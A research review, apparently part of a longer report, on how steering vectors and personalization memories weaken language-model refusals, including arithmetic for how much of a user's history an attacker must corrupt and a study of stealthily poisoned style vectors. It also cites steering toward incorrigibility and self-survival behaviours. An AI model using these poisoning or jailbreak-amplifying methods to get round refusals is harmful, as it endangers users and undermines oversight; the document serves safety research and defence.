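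They then sent the models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, at steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Some runs used the plain requests, and others added one of two simple jailbreaks, either prefix injection (an instruction to begin the answer with a particular sentence) or refusal suppression (an instruction not to use apologies or other typical refusal language).

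Depending on the trait and the model, steering raised the attack success rate by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50. The changes were typically under 15 points for plain requests and often over 30 with a jailbreak. In Li and colleagues' most striking example, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen answered 4 percent of the harmful requests without steering. A vector for self-awareness raised this to 42 percent without a jailbreak and to 80 percent with a simple one.

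A trait's name did not reliably predict how its vector would affect attack success. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally raised it, as one might expect of traits that make a model more accommodating. But vectors for coordinating with other AI systems and for opposing LGBTQ rights lowered it. Reversing a vector's sign roughly reversed its effect. Someone who approved vectors by their labels would therefore accept some that raise attack success and reject some that lower it.

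Tests of general ability wouldn't have revealed the problem either. Scores on two standard knowledge tests typically changed by less than 5 points, though one score changed by 12.

Li and colleagues suspected that the vectors' geometry mattered more than their meaning. For each vector they calculated how fast the attack success rate (ASR) rose with the steering strength:

slope = (ASR at 1.5 − ASR at −1.5) / 3

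They then fitted a straight line for each model, using its nine vectors as data points:

slope = γ₀ + γ₁ · cos(v, r̂)

The table shows R², the share of the variation in slopes that the line explains. A value of 1 would mean that cosine similarity with the refusal direction predicts the slope perfectly.

| Model | Plain requests | Prefix injection | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
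| Llama 2 7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

With prefix injection, cosine similarity explained at least 85 percent of the variance in five models and almost none in the smallest. The smallest model fits the pattern better in the other two columns, so it is an exception only for that jailbreak. Everywhere else, as expected, vectors raised attack success more the further they pointed away from refusal. However, each line has only nine data points. Li and colleagues also found that the vectors fell into two groups, one pointing with refusal and one against it. Two well-separated groups can produce a high R² even if the relationship within each group is weak.

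The lines were steeper in larger models. With prefix injection, γ₁ was −37 for Llama 2 and −193 for the largest Qwen. A vector with a cosine similarity 0.1 lower therefore added about 4 more percentage points per unit of strength in Llama 2 and about 19 more in the largest Qwen. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to a vector's alignment with refusal. Within the Qwen family, the lines do get steeper with size, but γ₁ also varies widely among the three 7-billion-parameter models, from −37 to −125. Since the calculation uses each vector at its original length, some of the difference may come from longer vectors.

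Overlap with the refusal direction predicts these effects but does not fully account for them. When Li and colleagues removed the refusal component from the vectors, the changes in attack success shrank by an average of only 11 to 25 percent, depending on the model. They offer two possible reasons: the vectors may also overlap with other refusal directions, and later layers of the model may rebuild the removed component.

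The overlap also changed how often the Qwen models wrongly refused harmless requests. The self-awareness vector, which points away from refusal, reduced these refusals, while the vector against LGBTQ rights sharply increased them. An attacker could, in principle, aim for the second effect to make someone's assistant useless.

### Vectors built for helpfulness and formatting

Xiong and colleagues, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and IBM, studied a more realistic situation, in which a developer steers a model to make it more useful and an attacker who can't see or change the steering vector sends the model harmful requests. They tested Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 billion) and Gemma (7 billion), and computed two steering vectors for each model.

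Xiong and colleagues built the compliance vector from 100 harmless instructions. They followed each one once with the start of a refusal and once with the start of a helpful answer, then used principal component analysis to find the direction between the two. The other vector was meant to produce answers in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. It was the mean difference between 400 requests with an instruction to answer in JSON and the same requests without it.

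Both vectors had their intended effects. The compliance vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 18 to 1 percent in Gemma, from 9 to 6 percent in Llama 2 and from 2 to 0 percent in Llama 3. The JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON answers by 6 to 13 percentage points.

The vectors also made the models less safe. Xiong and colleagues first sent the models the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench without any jailbreak. The compliance vector raised Llama 3's attack success rate from 2 to 38.5 percent, and the JSON vector raised Llama 2's from 0 to 11.5 percent.

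They then added CoP, an automated attack that keeps rewriting a request until the model answers. Against Llama 2, CoP succeeded 77 percent of the time on its own, 95 percent with the compliance vector and 89 percent with the JSON vector. The compliance vector raised CoP's success rate against Llama 3 from 73 to 93 percent. Against Gemma, CoP succeeded 93.5 percent of the time with the compliance vector and 90.3 percent with the JSON vector.

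Two weaker automated attacks, PAIR and TAP, also succeeded more often against a steered Llama 2. PAIR's success rate rose from 10 percent to 20 percent with the compliance vector and 14 percent with the JSON vector. TAP's rose from 20 percent to 34 and 26 percent, respectively. Those tests used only 50 requests, however, so the JSON vector added only two successes for PAIR and three for TAP.

Results on SORRY-Bench, a second set of harmful requests, show how much the measured refusal rate depends on the judge. Xiong and colleagues counted refusals with two automatic judges, one based on the small language model RoBERTa and the other on the larger Mistral. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model refused.

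| Model | Judge | No steering | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | RoBERTa | 85 | 79 | 75 |
| Llama 2 7B | Mistral | 90 | 83 | 86 |
| Llama 3 8B | RoBERTa | 25 | 11 | 23 |
| Llama 3 8B | Mistral | 86 | 30 | 83 |
| Gemma 7B | RoBERTa | 85 | 53 | 70 |
| Gemma 7B | Mistral | 90 | 68 | 85 |

Steering lowered the refusal rate in every row. But the judges' refusal rates for Llama 3 differ widely even before steering, at 25 and 86 percent, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. By the Mistral judge's scores, the JSON vector lowered the rate by only 3 to 5 percentage points.

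The compliance result is less surprising given how the vector was made. Although the instructions were harmless, the vector came from comparing refusals with helpful answers, so it was already close to an anti-refusal direction. The JSON vector is better evidence about style, because its data had nothing to do with refusing.

### Do the first few words decide?

Xiong and colleagues explain both results through the way a model begins its answer. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the probability of a whole answer y to a request x is a product:

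P(y | x) = P(first k tokens | x) · P(remaining tokens | x, first k tokens)

Refusals tend to open with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". Xiong and colleagues draw on a 2024 hypothesis by Qi and colleagues that safety training mainly affects these opening tokens. If steering makes the stock phrase less likely, the model starts as if it were going to help, and the most probable continuation is to keep helping. A vector that favours JSON could have this effect by putting an opening brace where the apology would have been.

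To test the idea, they compared steered and unsteered versions of Llama 3 and Gemma on 125 harmful answers that another model had written. At each token they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two versions' next-token predictions. This is the sum of p · log(p/q) over all possible tokens, where p is the probability one version gives a token and q is the probability the other gives it. It is zero when the predictions are identical. The divergence was greatest over the first few tokens and then quickly levelled off.

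That pattern fits the explanation, but almost any vector that changes how answers begin would produce it. A stronger test would be to switch off the steering for the opening tokens and see whether the refusals come back.

Xiong and colleagues also plotted Llama 3's activations for harmful and harmless requests, taken at a late layer, on a two-dimensional map and drew a line between the two groups. The compliance vector moved about 61 percent of the harmful requests to the harmless side, and the JSON vector moved about 58 percent. The researchers caution that such a map is only illustrative. The behavioural results support their caution, since the JSON vector lowered Llama 3's refusal rate on SORRY-Bench by only 2 or 3 points. The model probably still refused most of the requests that crossed the line.

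If the opening words matter, some personal styles could be riskier than others. A user who always gets straight to the point might end up with a vector that discourages preambles, including apologies. This is a guess that nobody appears to have tested.

### Random directions

The Munich results suggest a simple safety check that measures a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction and rejects the vector if it points against that direction. But Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues found in *The Rogue Scalpel* (2026) that vectors can weaken refusals without any overlap with the refusal direction.

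The researchers steered open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families and tested them on the same 100 requests from JailbreakBench. Without steering, the models gave no harmful answers. In the main test, the researchers added 1,000 vectors in random directions. They kept the strength low enough to leave general knowledge largely intact, though the vectors were at least half as long as a typical activation. Averaged over all vectors and requests, the rate of harmful answers was 4.6 percent for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 3.8 percent for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. Llama's rate ranged from 13 percent for fraud to 0.1 percent for sexual content and economic harm.

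Korznikov and colleagues also tried 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder that Goodfire had trained for Llama 3.1. The average rate was again 4.6 percent. 817 features led the model to answer at least one harmful request, and 353 led it to answer at least five. With the most harmful feature, the model answered 35 requests. Some of the most harmful features corresponded to innocuous ideas such as brand identity, lists of options, and verbs like "might" and "could". When the researchers applied the brand-identity feature through Goodfire's public interface at its default settings, the model wrote a scam email.

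These results are hard to explain with a single refusal direction, because a random vector hardly overlaps with it. The squares of a unit vector's d components add up to 1, so in a random vector each square averages 1/d, and the cosine similarity with any fixed direction is typically about 1/√d. Llama 3.1's activations have 4,096 components, which gives 1/64, or about 0.016. Half of the random vectors would also point slightly toward refusal. Yet 387 of the 1,000 random vectors got Llama to answer five or more harmful requests.

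Korznikov and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and each of the 30 most harmful features. It averaged 0.027, and was 0.005 for the most harmful one.

In these experiments, a vector that worked on one category of request was often no more likely than average to work on another. This also doesn't fit a single direction, because a vector that lowered the model's tendency to refuse should work on many requests, beginning with the borderline ones. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that steering disrupts how refusal forms in the early and middle layers, where random vectors did the most damage. Steering late layers had much less effect. StyleVector worked best from the middle layers onward, so the two regions partly overlap.

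The Munich results can still be right, because Li and colleagues' measure leaves out this kind of disruption. Their slope subtracts the attack success rate at −1.5 from the rate at 1.5. If a vector generally disrupts the model and raises attack success by 5 points in both directions, the increases cancel and the slope is zero. Cosine similarity could therefore explain most of the slope while a smaller, less predictable effect remains. A check based on the refusal direction would catch a vector that points strongly against refusal, but it would miss one that raises attack success in other ways.

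Some of the steered answers also suggest that the opening words don't fully determine what follows, because they began cautiously and still became unsafe. In the scam example, Llama began with a note that it wasn't really going to write the email, and then wrote it. Other answers opened by calling the request hypothetical or fictional.

Weak effects can also add up. Korznikov and colleagues averaged 20 random vectors that had each made a model comply with the same harmful request, then tested the average on the other 99 requests. Harmful answers became about four times as common as with a single random vector, and in the 7-billion-parameter Falcon 3 they rose from 5.7 to 63.4 percent. This attack requires adding chosen vectors and watching the results, which someone who can only write into a user's history can't do. But StyleVector is also an average, so a slight shift shared by many history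 entries would survive in the same way.

### Harmless memories can have the same effect as text

Personal information can weaken refusals without any steering. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced PS-Bench, a test of chatbots that remember their users. Each chatbot receives the conversation history of one of ten fictional people, with ordinary details about their hobbies, work and plans, and is then asked harmful questions. The chatbot retrieves three memories for each question and adds them to its prompt. For comparison, the same model answers the same questions with no memories.

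Guo and colleagues combined five language models with five memory systems. The table shows the average attack success rate across eight kinds of harmful questions.

| Model | No memories | With memories (lowest to highest of five systems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

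The rate rose in all 25 combinations, by 16 to 244 percent in relative terms. The largest relative increase, for DeepSeek, was 22 percentage points from a low starting point. Nobody had tampered with the memories, so the increase is a side effect of personalization rather than the result of an attack.

Guo and colleagues attribute the weaker refusals to what they call intent legitimation, in which the memories make a harmful question seem to have an innocent purpose. In their example, a chatbot that knows its user likes hiking treats a dangerous request as a question about campfires. To test this, they added conversations on one theme, such as depression or money trouble, to the histories. Attack success rose mainly for questions related to the theme and stayed level or fell for the others, which suggests that the content of the memories matters more than their presence.

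Guo and colleagues also rewrote the harmful questions to suit each person's life and way of talking. These versions were about as effective as the originals when the model had no memories, but succeeded much more often when it did. The rise was greatest for a character who had lost close family and friends and relied on the chatbot for emotional support.

In Qwen3-8B, the researchers found the direction that best separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding memories to the prompt moved the activations for harmful questions along this direction toward the harmless side, much as steering did in Xiong and colleagues' map. Personal context in the prompt and a vector added to the activations may weaken refusals through similar mechanisms, although similar movement on a plot doesn't prove it.

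Guo and colleagues also tried a remedy that checks the retrieved memories and reminds the model not to use personal information to justify unsafe requests. With GPT-4o-mini, it cut the attack success rate from about 29 percent to between 19 and 24 percent, depending on the memory system. They take this as evidence for intent legitimation. But in two of the three systems, the rate fell below the model's 23.1 percent rate without memories, so the reminder must have made the model more cautious in general as well as correcting the effect of the memories.

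### How closely the tests match a personalization vector

The JSON vector is the closest to StyleVector in purpose, since it changes the form of an answer, and both are mean differences. However, the JSON vector comes from comparing two prompts, whereas StyleVector comes from comparing two responses. Not every formatting vector is a risk. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026), which studies deliberately poisoned vectors, reports that the clean vector for bullet points is at a large angle to the anti-refusal direction.

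The Munich vectors also use the mean difference, and a user's writing could easily express openness or a wish to please. But the Munich contrast pairs differ in a single letter, while a user's response and a neutral one differ in many ways. So a personalization vector would probably blend several traits, some of which might push the model toward refusal and others away from it.

The other vectors are less like those a style system would use. The compliance vector targets refusal directly, which no style system is designed to do. Random vectors don't resemble anyone's writing, but they show that a vector can weaken refusal without being related to it. Sparse-autoencoder features are relevant mostly to GLASS, which averages many of them instead of amplifying one. PS-Bench is the only one of these tests that starts from a personal history, but it doesn't use a steering vector.

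None of these groups reported the cosine similarity between real users' personalization vectors and the refusal direction, which is the most useful missing number. Anyone with an open model and a personalization benchmark could measure it.

The steering tests all used open models, several of them old. Llama 2 came out in 2023, and Gemma 7B, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 in 2024. Newer models may refuse more robustly, but size alone didn't protect the models tested. The largest Qwen in the Munich study was among the most affected, and steering with a random vector made the 70-billion-parameter Llama give harmful answers about a quarter of the time when Korznikov and colleagues chose the steering strength that did the most damage.

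## How much of a history must be corrupted to turn the vector?

In StyleVector, the influence of planted entries depends on what share of the history they make up and how strongly each one points against refusal. The smaller the share, the more strongly each entry has to point that way. For a mean difference, arithmetic gives the exact trade-off, but nobody appears to have measured the values for real users' histories. The closest experiment, a 2026 study of corrupted steering datasets, tests how bad entries change a vector and how the changed vector affects a model, but for traits other than refusal.

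### The arithmetic of a mean difference

Each history entry contributes one difference, pᵢ − nᵢ, between the activation for the user's response and the activation for the neutral one. Suppose an attacker controls a share e of the entries. If c is the average difference over the genuine entries and b is the average over the planted ones, the personalization vector is

s = (1 − e) · c + e · b

Let a be the anti-refusal direction, divided by its own norm. The part of s that lies along a is

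s · a = (1 − e)(c · a) + e (b · a)

Suppose the genuine entries contribute nothing along a, so c · a is zero, and write q for b · a, the average amount that each planted entry contributes. Then

s · a = e · q

Doubling either the share or q doubles the push against refusal. The formula has no safe threshold below which planted entries have no effect.

Planted entries also dilute the genuine ones. If they add nothing to the user's style, the style part of the vector shrinks from L, the length of the clean vector, to (1 − e) · L. The two parts are at right angles, so the cosine similarity between s and the anti-refusal direction is

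cos = e · q / √( ((1 − e) · L)² + (e · q)² )

To reach a cosine similarity of k, the attacker therefore needs

q = L · ((1 − e) / e) · k / √(1 − k²)

The table gives calculated values for different shares of corrupted entries, using an illustrative clean vector of length 10 and a target cosine of 0.3. The target is realistic, because the poisoned vectors in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* had average cosines of 0.22 to 0.59 with the anti-refusal direction and did weaken refusals. The attacker in those experiments could edit every contrast pair, so the results don't show what happens when only some entries are corrupted.

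| Share of entries corrupted | Style part of the vector | Anti-refusal part needed | q needed per planted entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 | 3.1 | 311 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 3.0 | 60 |
| 10% | 9.0 | 2.8 | 28 |
| 20% | 8.0 | 2.5 | 13 |
| 30% | 7.0 | 2.2 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 1.6 | 3.1 |

Raising corruption from 10 to 30 percent cuts the required q to about a quarter, because the extra entries add to the anti-refusal part and dilute the style. The vectors in the table all have the same angle, but at a fixed steering strength, the one with 10 percent corruption moves the activations 2.8 units against refusal, and the one with 30 percent moves them 2.2.

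Whether a q of 28 is plausible depends on how long a single entry's difference usually is. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) measured this for 36 multiple-choice datasets in Llama 2 7B. In the datasets easiest to steer, a single difference was on average about twice as long as the mean of all the differences. In the hardest, it was more than four times as long, because the differences pointed in many directions and largely cancelled when averaged.

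If a user's history behaves like this, a clean vector of length 10 comes from entries whose differences have lengths of about 20 to 40. An attacker who controls 10 percent of the entries would need each one's difference to point almost entirely against refusal or to be unusually long. With 30 percent, a planted difference of ordinary length would need a cosine of only about 0.2 to 0.4 with the anti-refusal direction. With 1 percent, it would have to be 8 to 16 times the typical length. That looks very hard to achieve with ordinary text, since Braun found that the lengths within each dataset clustered around their average, although people's free writing may vary more than answers to multiple-choice questions.

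The arithmetic is different if the system uses principal component analysis, which picks one direction instead of blending them. In the same example, the planted entries would have no effect on the direction until q reached 30 (at a 10 percent share) or about 15 (at 30 percent), when it would switch entirely to the anti-refusal axis. The scatter in a real history would make the switch less abrupt. Because the method doesn't distinguish a direction from its opposite, the result could also point toward refusal.

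### Short histories and small selections

An attacker usually adds entries to a history rather than replacing existing ones. Adding m entries to k genuine ones makes the corrupted share m / (m + k), so a shorter history takes fewer added entries to reach the same share. The next table applies this formula to the average history lengths Zhang and colleagues report for their six tasks, rounded to whole entries.

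| Task | Average history | Planted entries for a 10% share | Planted entries for a 30% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 18 | 2 | 8 |
| Product reviews | 34 | 4 | 15 |
| Reddit posts | 50 | 6 | 22 |
| Paper titles | 90 | 10 | 39 |
| Paper abstracts | 120 | 14 | 52 |
| News headlines | 287 | 32 | 123 |

Someone with brief access to an account could plausibly add two tweets, but adding 123 headlines would take sustained effort. Du and colleagues note that new users often have fewer than ten interactions, and one planted entry among nine genuine ones makes up 10 percent of the history.

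An operator could wait for more data before steering, but has little incentive to. When Du and colleagues varied the length of users' histories in the abstract-writing task, StyleVector's ROUGE-1 score was 0.383 both with about 6 entries per user and with about 59. The prompts also contained examples of the user's writing, which may have hidden some of the benefit of a better vector.

Retrieval has a similar effect to a short history because FleetPilot averages only K vectors. If K were 5, one retrieved vector from a planted entry would make up 20 percent of the average, even in a history of thousands of entries. FleetPilot also ranks entries by inner product without correcting for vector length, so an entry with an unusually long key vector could rank highly for many unrelated queries.

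But the contribution q works differently in FleetPilot. A planted response largely cancels out of its own entry's vector and matters more as context for the user's genuine entries. With fewer than ten entries to choose from, the system could often retrieve it as context.

Short histories also produce noisy vectors without any attack. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that when one group of examples is fixed and the other is a random sample of size N, the total variance of the difference of means falls in proportion to 1/N. For a history of n independent entries, the typical length of the random error therefore falls as 1/√n. If each entry's difference has a length of 30 and the true style vector has a length of 10, the error has a length of about 9 for ten entries, almost as long as the style vector itself, and about 3 for a hundred.

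Braun compared vectors from random subsets of the data with a vector from 500 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) likewise reports that vectors start to converge beyond about 100 samples, with little gain after 160. Consistent data need fewer samples. When Braun's prompts used explicit instructions to bring out a behaviour and left off the answer, ten pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 in most datasets. A user with strong habits might therefore have a stable vector after a few messages.

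This noise is unlikely to weaken refusals much by itself. If an error of length 9 pointed in a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, its component along the anti-refusal direction would typically be about 0.14, far less than the 2.8 in the example. Real activations vary more along some directions than others, so the true figure could be higher. But the noise could make a planted shift harder to notice, because a new user's vector already changes a lot from one message to the next.

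The amount of data also affects how strongly a system should steer. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), vectors from small datasets worked best at lower strengths, while vectors from larger datasets kept improving at higher strengths. Zhang and colleagues choose one strength per task, not per user. If the same pattern holds for personal histories, a strength that suits long-standing users could be too high for new ones and would amplify whatever a planted entry had added.

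### A lopsided history with no attacker

Even harmless entries can turn a vector if they share something besides the intended trait. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, using ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. They sorted the training instructions into five topic groups and built two datasets of equal size for each concept. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other took about 90 percent of its examples from a single group.

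Xenos and colleagues computed an ordinary mean-based vector by subtracting the average over all concepts from the average for the target concept. With the lopsided data, this vector had a cosine of 0.85 with the direction for the overrepresented topic, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583, so the topic accounted for the whole loss.

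Most attackers could not get close to a 90 percent share, but many people write mainly about one topic. StyleVector should be less sensitive to a dominant topic than the vectors in the experiment, because its subtraction cancels much of the topic.

### Three kinds of corruption

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, made the most thorough test of partly corrupted data. They used three open models, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral and OLMo 2. In each, they steered toward six behaviours from Anthropic's evaluation datasets:

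- coordinating with other AI systems;
- preferring immediate rewards;
- seeking power;
- seeking wealth;
- wanting to survive;
- incorrigibility, which means resisting changes to one's goals.

Each behaviour had 1,000 contrast pairs, made from questions with one answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. Anderson and colleagues computed the vectors from 800 pairs and tested them on the other 200. Their main score was the average gap between the logits of the two answers, so a higher score means the model leans more toward the behaviour. They chose the steering strength using the clean vector and kept it fixed as they corrupted up to 40 percent of the training pairs. They ran each test three times, randomly choosing which pairs to corrupt each time.

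*Random corruption* replaced pairs with strings of random characters of similar length. It had little effect on steering in most cases.

*Mislabelling* swapped the two answers in a pair, so that it pointed away from the behaviour. Steering became clearly weaker for most behaviours once more than 20 percent of the pairs were swapped.

*Coordinated corruption* replaced pairs with pairs for one of the other five behaviours. Of the three, it is the closest to an attack and did the most damage. It could weaken the intended behaviour and make the model show more of the injected one.

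The effect of coordinated corruption depended on how similar the two behaviours' clean vectors were. The vectors for coordinating with other AIs and for incorrigibility pointed in roughly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.67 in Llama. Mixing incorrigibility pairs into the coordination data reduced coordination and increased incorrigibility. When the two vectors pointed in similar directions, as with power and wealth (0.77), the changes were smaller and less consistent. The intended behaviour sometimes became stronger, but the model still shifted clearly toward the injected one.

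When Anderson and colleagues repeated the coordination and incorrigibility test in Mistral and OLMo, coordination fell much as it had in Llama, but incorrigibility, the injected behaviour, did not rise. They describe such differences as uncommon and suggest that the models may tolerate different ranges of steering vectors. An attacker who tests planted entries on one model therefore can't be sure of the same result on another.

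They conclude that steering withstands corruption of up to 10 to 20 percent of the data but can change dramatically beyond that. This range describes the average response across six behaviours. It isn't a safety limit, because the vector starts to move with the first planted entry.

The share of questions on which the model chose the behaviour's answer showed mostly the same pattern, as did another language model's ratings of free-form answers, though both measures were noisier. Training on 8,068 pairs instead of 800 reduced the variation between runs but didn't change the effect of corrupting the same share of the data. One of the tested averaging methods that give outliers less weight prevented much of the damage.

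### A change of angle and a change of length

Anderson and colleagues use two measurements to explain the differences between the three kinds of corruption. The cosine similarity between the corrupted and clean vectors shows whether the vector has turned. The length of the corrupted vector's projection onto the clean one shows how much of the intended push is left.

Random corruption shortened the vector but barely changed its angle. The formula for s predicts this if the junk pairs have no consistent difference, because b is then close to zero and s is about (1 − e) · c. Mislabelling shortened the vector more. A swapped pair contributes the opposite of a genuine one, so b is about −c and s is about (1 − 2e) · c, which means that half the intended push is lost at 25 percent corruption and all of it at 50 percent.

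Coordinated corruption also turned the vector. The table gives calculated values, not measurements from the study, for a simplified case in which the clean vectors for the two behaviours are equally long and at right angles.

| Share corrupted | Length left, random | Length left, mislabelled | Coordinated, cosine with intended trait | Coordinated, cosine with second trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 80% | 0.99 | 0.11 |
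| 20% | 80% | 60% | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 30% | 70% | 40% | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| 40% | 60% | 20% | 0.83 | 0.55 |

The last two columns show how the intended trait can survive while another is added. When 20 percent of the history is corrupted, the vector turns by only 14 degrees. Its cosine with the intended trait is still 0.97, but its cosine with the second trait has risen from 0 to 0.24. For a small angle θ in radians, the cosine with the intended trait falls by about θ²/2, while the cosine with the second trait rises by about θ. Because θ²/2 is much smaller than θ, the second trait appears well before the first noticeably fades.

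A style vector and the anti-refusal direction probably resemble this case. The clean vectors in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* had cosines between -0.10 and 0.10 with the anti-refusal direction. A user whose vector had turned by 14 degrees would still get answers in their style and have no obvious reason to complain. A test of general knowledge would give little warning, as in the Munich study, since Anderson and colleagues found that corruption hardly changed the scores.

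Corruption works differently when the traits are opposed. Suppose two clean vectors are equally long and have a cosine of −0.67, like those for coordination and incorrigibility. The clean coordination vector then pushes against incorrigibility with 67 percent of its length. Corrupting 20 percent of the data reduces this to 34 percent, and corrupting 40 percent reduces it to almost zero. In this simplified case, the model becomes more incorrigible because the vector stops suppressing the trait, not because it starts to promote it. This may account for part of the increase that Anderson and colleagues measured in Llama.

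They consider a loss of length less serious than a change of angle, since an operator can restore the length by raising the steering strength. For personalization, a loss of length is mostly a nuisance. Meaningless entries would make the answers less like the user's own writing but wouldn't push the model in any particular direction. Restoring the length after coordinated corruption would be riskier, because it would also enlarge the injected part.

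### From 800 pairs to a hundred messages

The geometry should carry over to personal histories because it follows from averaging, but the 10 to 20 percent range is much less certain to apply.

When 10 percent of 800 pairs are corrupted, differences between individual texts largely cancel in the average of the 80 corrupted pairs. In a ten-message history, the same share is a single message, so the outcome depends on the activation difference that message produces. Results would vary much more from user to user, with some attacks failing and others having a large effect. Anderson and colleagues tested a dataset ten times larger than their main one but none as small as a new user's history. A history of a hundred messages is closer in size to the 800 pairs, but its random error would still be nearly three times as large.

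The attacker in the study also had more control than someone who writes into a StyleVector history. Anderson and colleagues replaced both halves of a contrast pair, but the history writer can't supply the neutral response. Planted text can still imitate coordinated corruption if it shows a trait that the neutral response lacks. The history writer can't mislabel pairs, because that requires swapping the two halves. The closest substitute would be to write responses that differ from the neutral text in the opposite way to the user's, such as long, formal messages for someone who is brief and casual.

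Multiple-choice pairs are also far more uniform than personal messages. A user's genuine entries are probably less consistent, which shortens the clean vector and lowers the q an attacker needs. But this variety may make it harder to write an entry whose difference points cleanly in one chosen direction.

The biggest gap is that the six behaviours do not include refusal. The study's score measures a gradual lean toward one of two answers, but a refusal either happens or doesn't, so the score is a poor guide to how many refusals a given shift would remove. Researchers also usually measure the refusal direction at the end of a request, whereas StyleVector records activations at the end of a response. An entry could lean strongly toward compliance at one position and only weakly at the other, so its q would have to be measured directly.

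The pairs that Anderson and colleagues injected openly displayed the second behaviour. The equivalent for refusal would be a history in which the user's responses comply with harmful requests that the neutral model refuses. Each entry would contrast compliance with refusal, much like the data Xiong and colleagues used for their compliance vector, and would probably have a large q. A content filter could also detect such entries easily. An attacker who has to make the text look innocent may get a smaller q from each entry, and would then need to corrupt a larger share of the history.

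## Can the corrupted text look harmless?

Text that turns a steering vector against refusal can look harmless. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026), Abzal Aidakhmetov, Donato Crisostomi and colleagues replaced a few words in ordinary requests with words of similar meaning, and the vectors computed from those requests weakened refusals. Their attacker had far more control than someone who writes into a user's history, so the experiment doesn't show that an attacker could get such text into a history.

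### A shared dataset with a few words changed

People who steer open models share contrast pairs and finished vectors online. The attacker in this study has white-box access to the model and publishes a package advertised as doing something harmless, such as making the model answer in Spanish. The package contains the texts, the vector, a recommended steering strength and a certificate that lets the user recompute the vector and confirm that it matches. The victim recomputes the vector, reads the texts and tries the package on harmless prompts before relying on it.

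Each contrast pair was one request with and without an instruction, such as one to answer in Spanish. The attack left the instruction unchanged and replaced other words in both versions. A program looked for replacements that would turn the vector toward the anti-refusal direction.

This works because the direction for a style need not be at right angles to the direction for refusal. Replacing a word in a request slightly shifts the activation of the request's last token. The shifts from ordinary rewording would mostly cancel in the average, but shifts from substitutions chosen to push in the same direction add up.

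Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with four advertised behaviours: Spanish, French, all lower case and bold text. Each of the eight combinations of model and behaviour had 20 contrast pairs. The researchers attacked each combination three times and averaged the results. The attack changed about 120 tokens across the 40 texts in those pairs, or 4 to 6 percent of the tokens it was allowed to change.

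The attack raised the vectors' average cosine similarity with the anti-refusal direction to between 0.22 and 0.59, from absolute values of at most 0.10. On 100 harmful requests, the poisoned vectors had attack success rates of 20 to 55 percent, 19 to 51 percentage points higher than the clean vectors at the same strength. Three language models judged each answer by majority vote and were unanimous on 96 percent. They counted looping or incoherent answers as safe, so garbled text didn't inflate the success rates.

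The table shows four of the eight combinations.

| Model and advertised behaviour | Increase in cosine | Increase in attack success (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, lower case | 0.47 | 51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, bold text | 0.49 | 44 |
| Gemma 2 2B, bold text | 0.37 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Spanish | 0.35 | 19 |

Vectors that turned further generally did more damage, though Llama's lower-case vector did the most damage and did not turn the furthest. That vector's attack success rate also varied the most between attempts, with an average of 55 percent and a standard deviation of 13 points. Extra length explains little of the effect, since the poisoned vector was between 0.96 and 1.20 times as long as the clean one in seven combinations, and in the eighth the clean vector was unusually short.

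Meanwhile, the advertised behaviour hardly changed. On 100 harmless prompts, poisoning changed the share of answers that showed this behaviour by at most 11 percentage points, and the largest changes were improvements. Llama's poisoned lower-case vector produced lower-case answers 91 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for the clean one.

Gemma's lower-case vector is an exception and doesn't support the claim of stealth. Even the clean version produced lower-case answers to only 14 percent of harmless prompts, so a user who tried the vector would have rejected it whether or not it was poisoned. The clean version also made Gemma answer 25 percent of the harmful requests, compared with less than 11 percent for the other seven clean vectors. The poisoned version made Gemma answer 49 percent.

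### Why the usual checks find nothing

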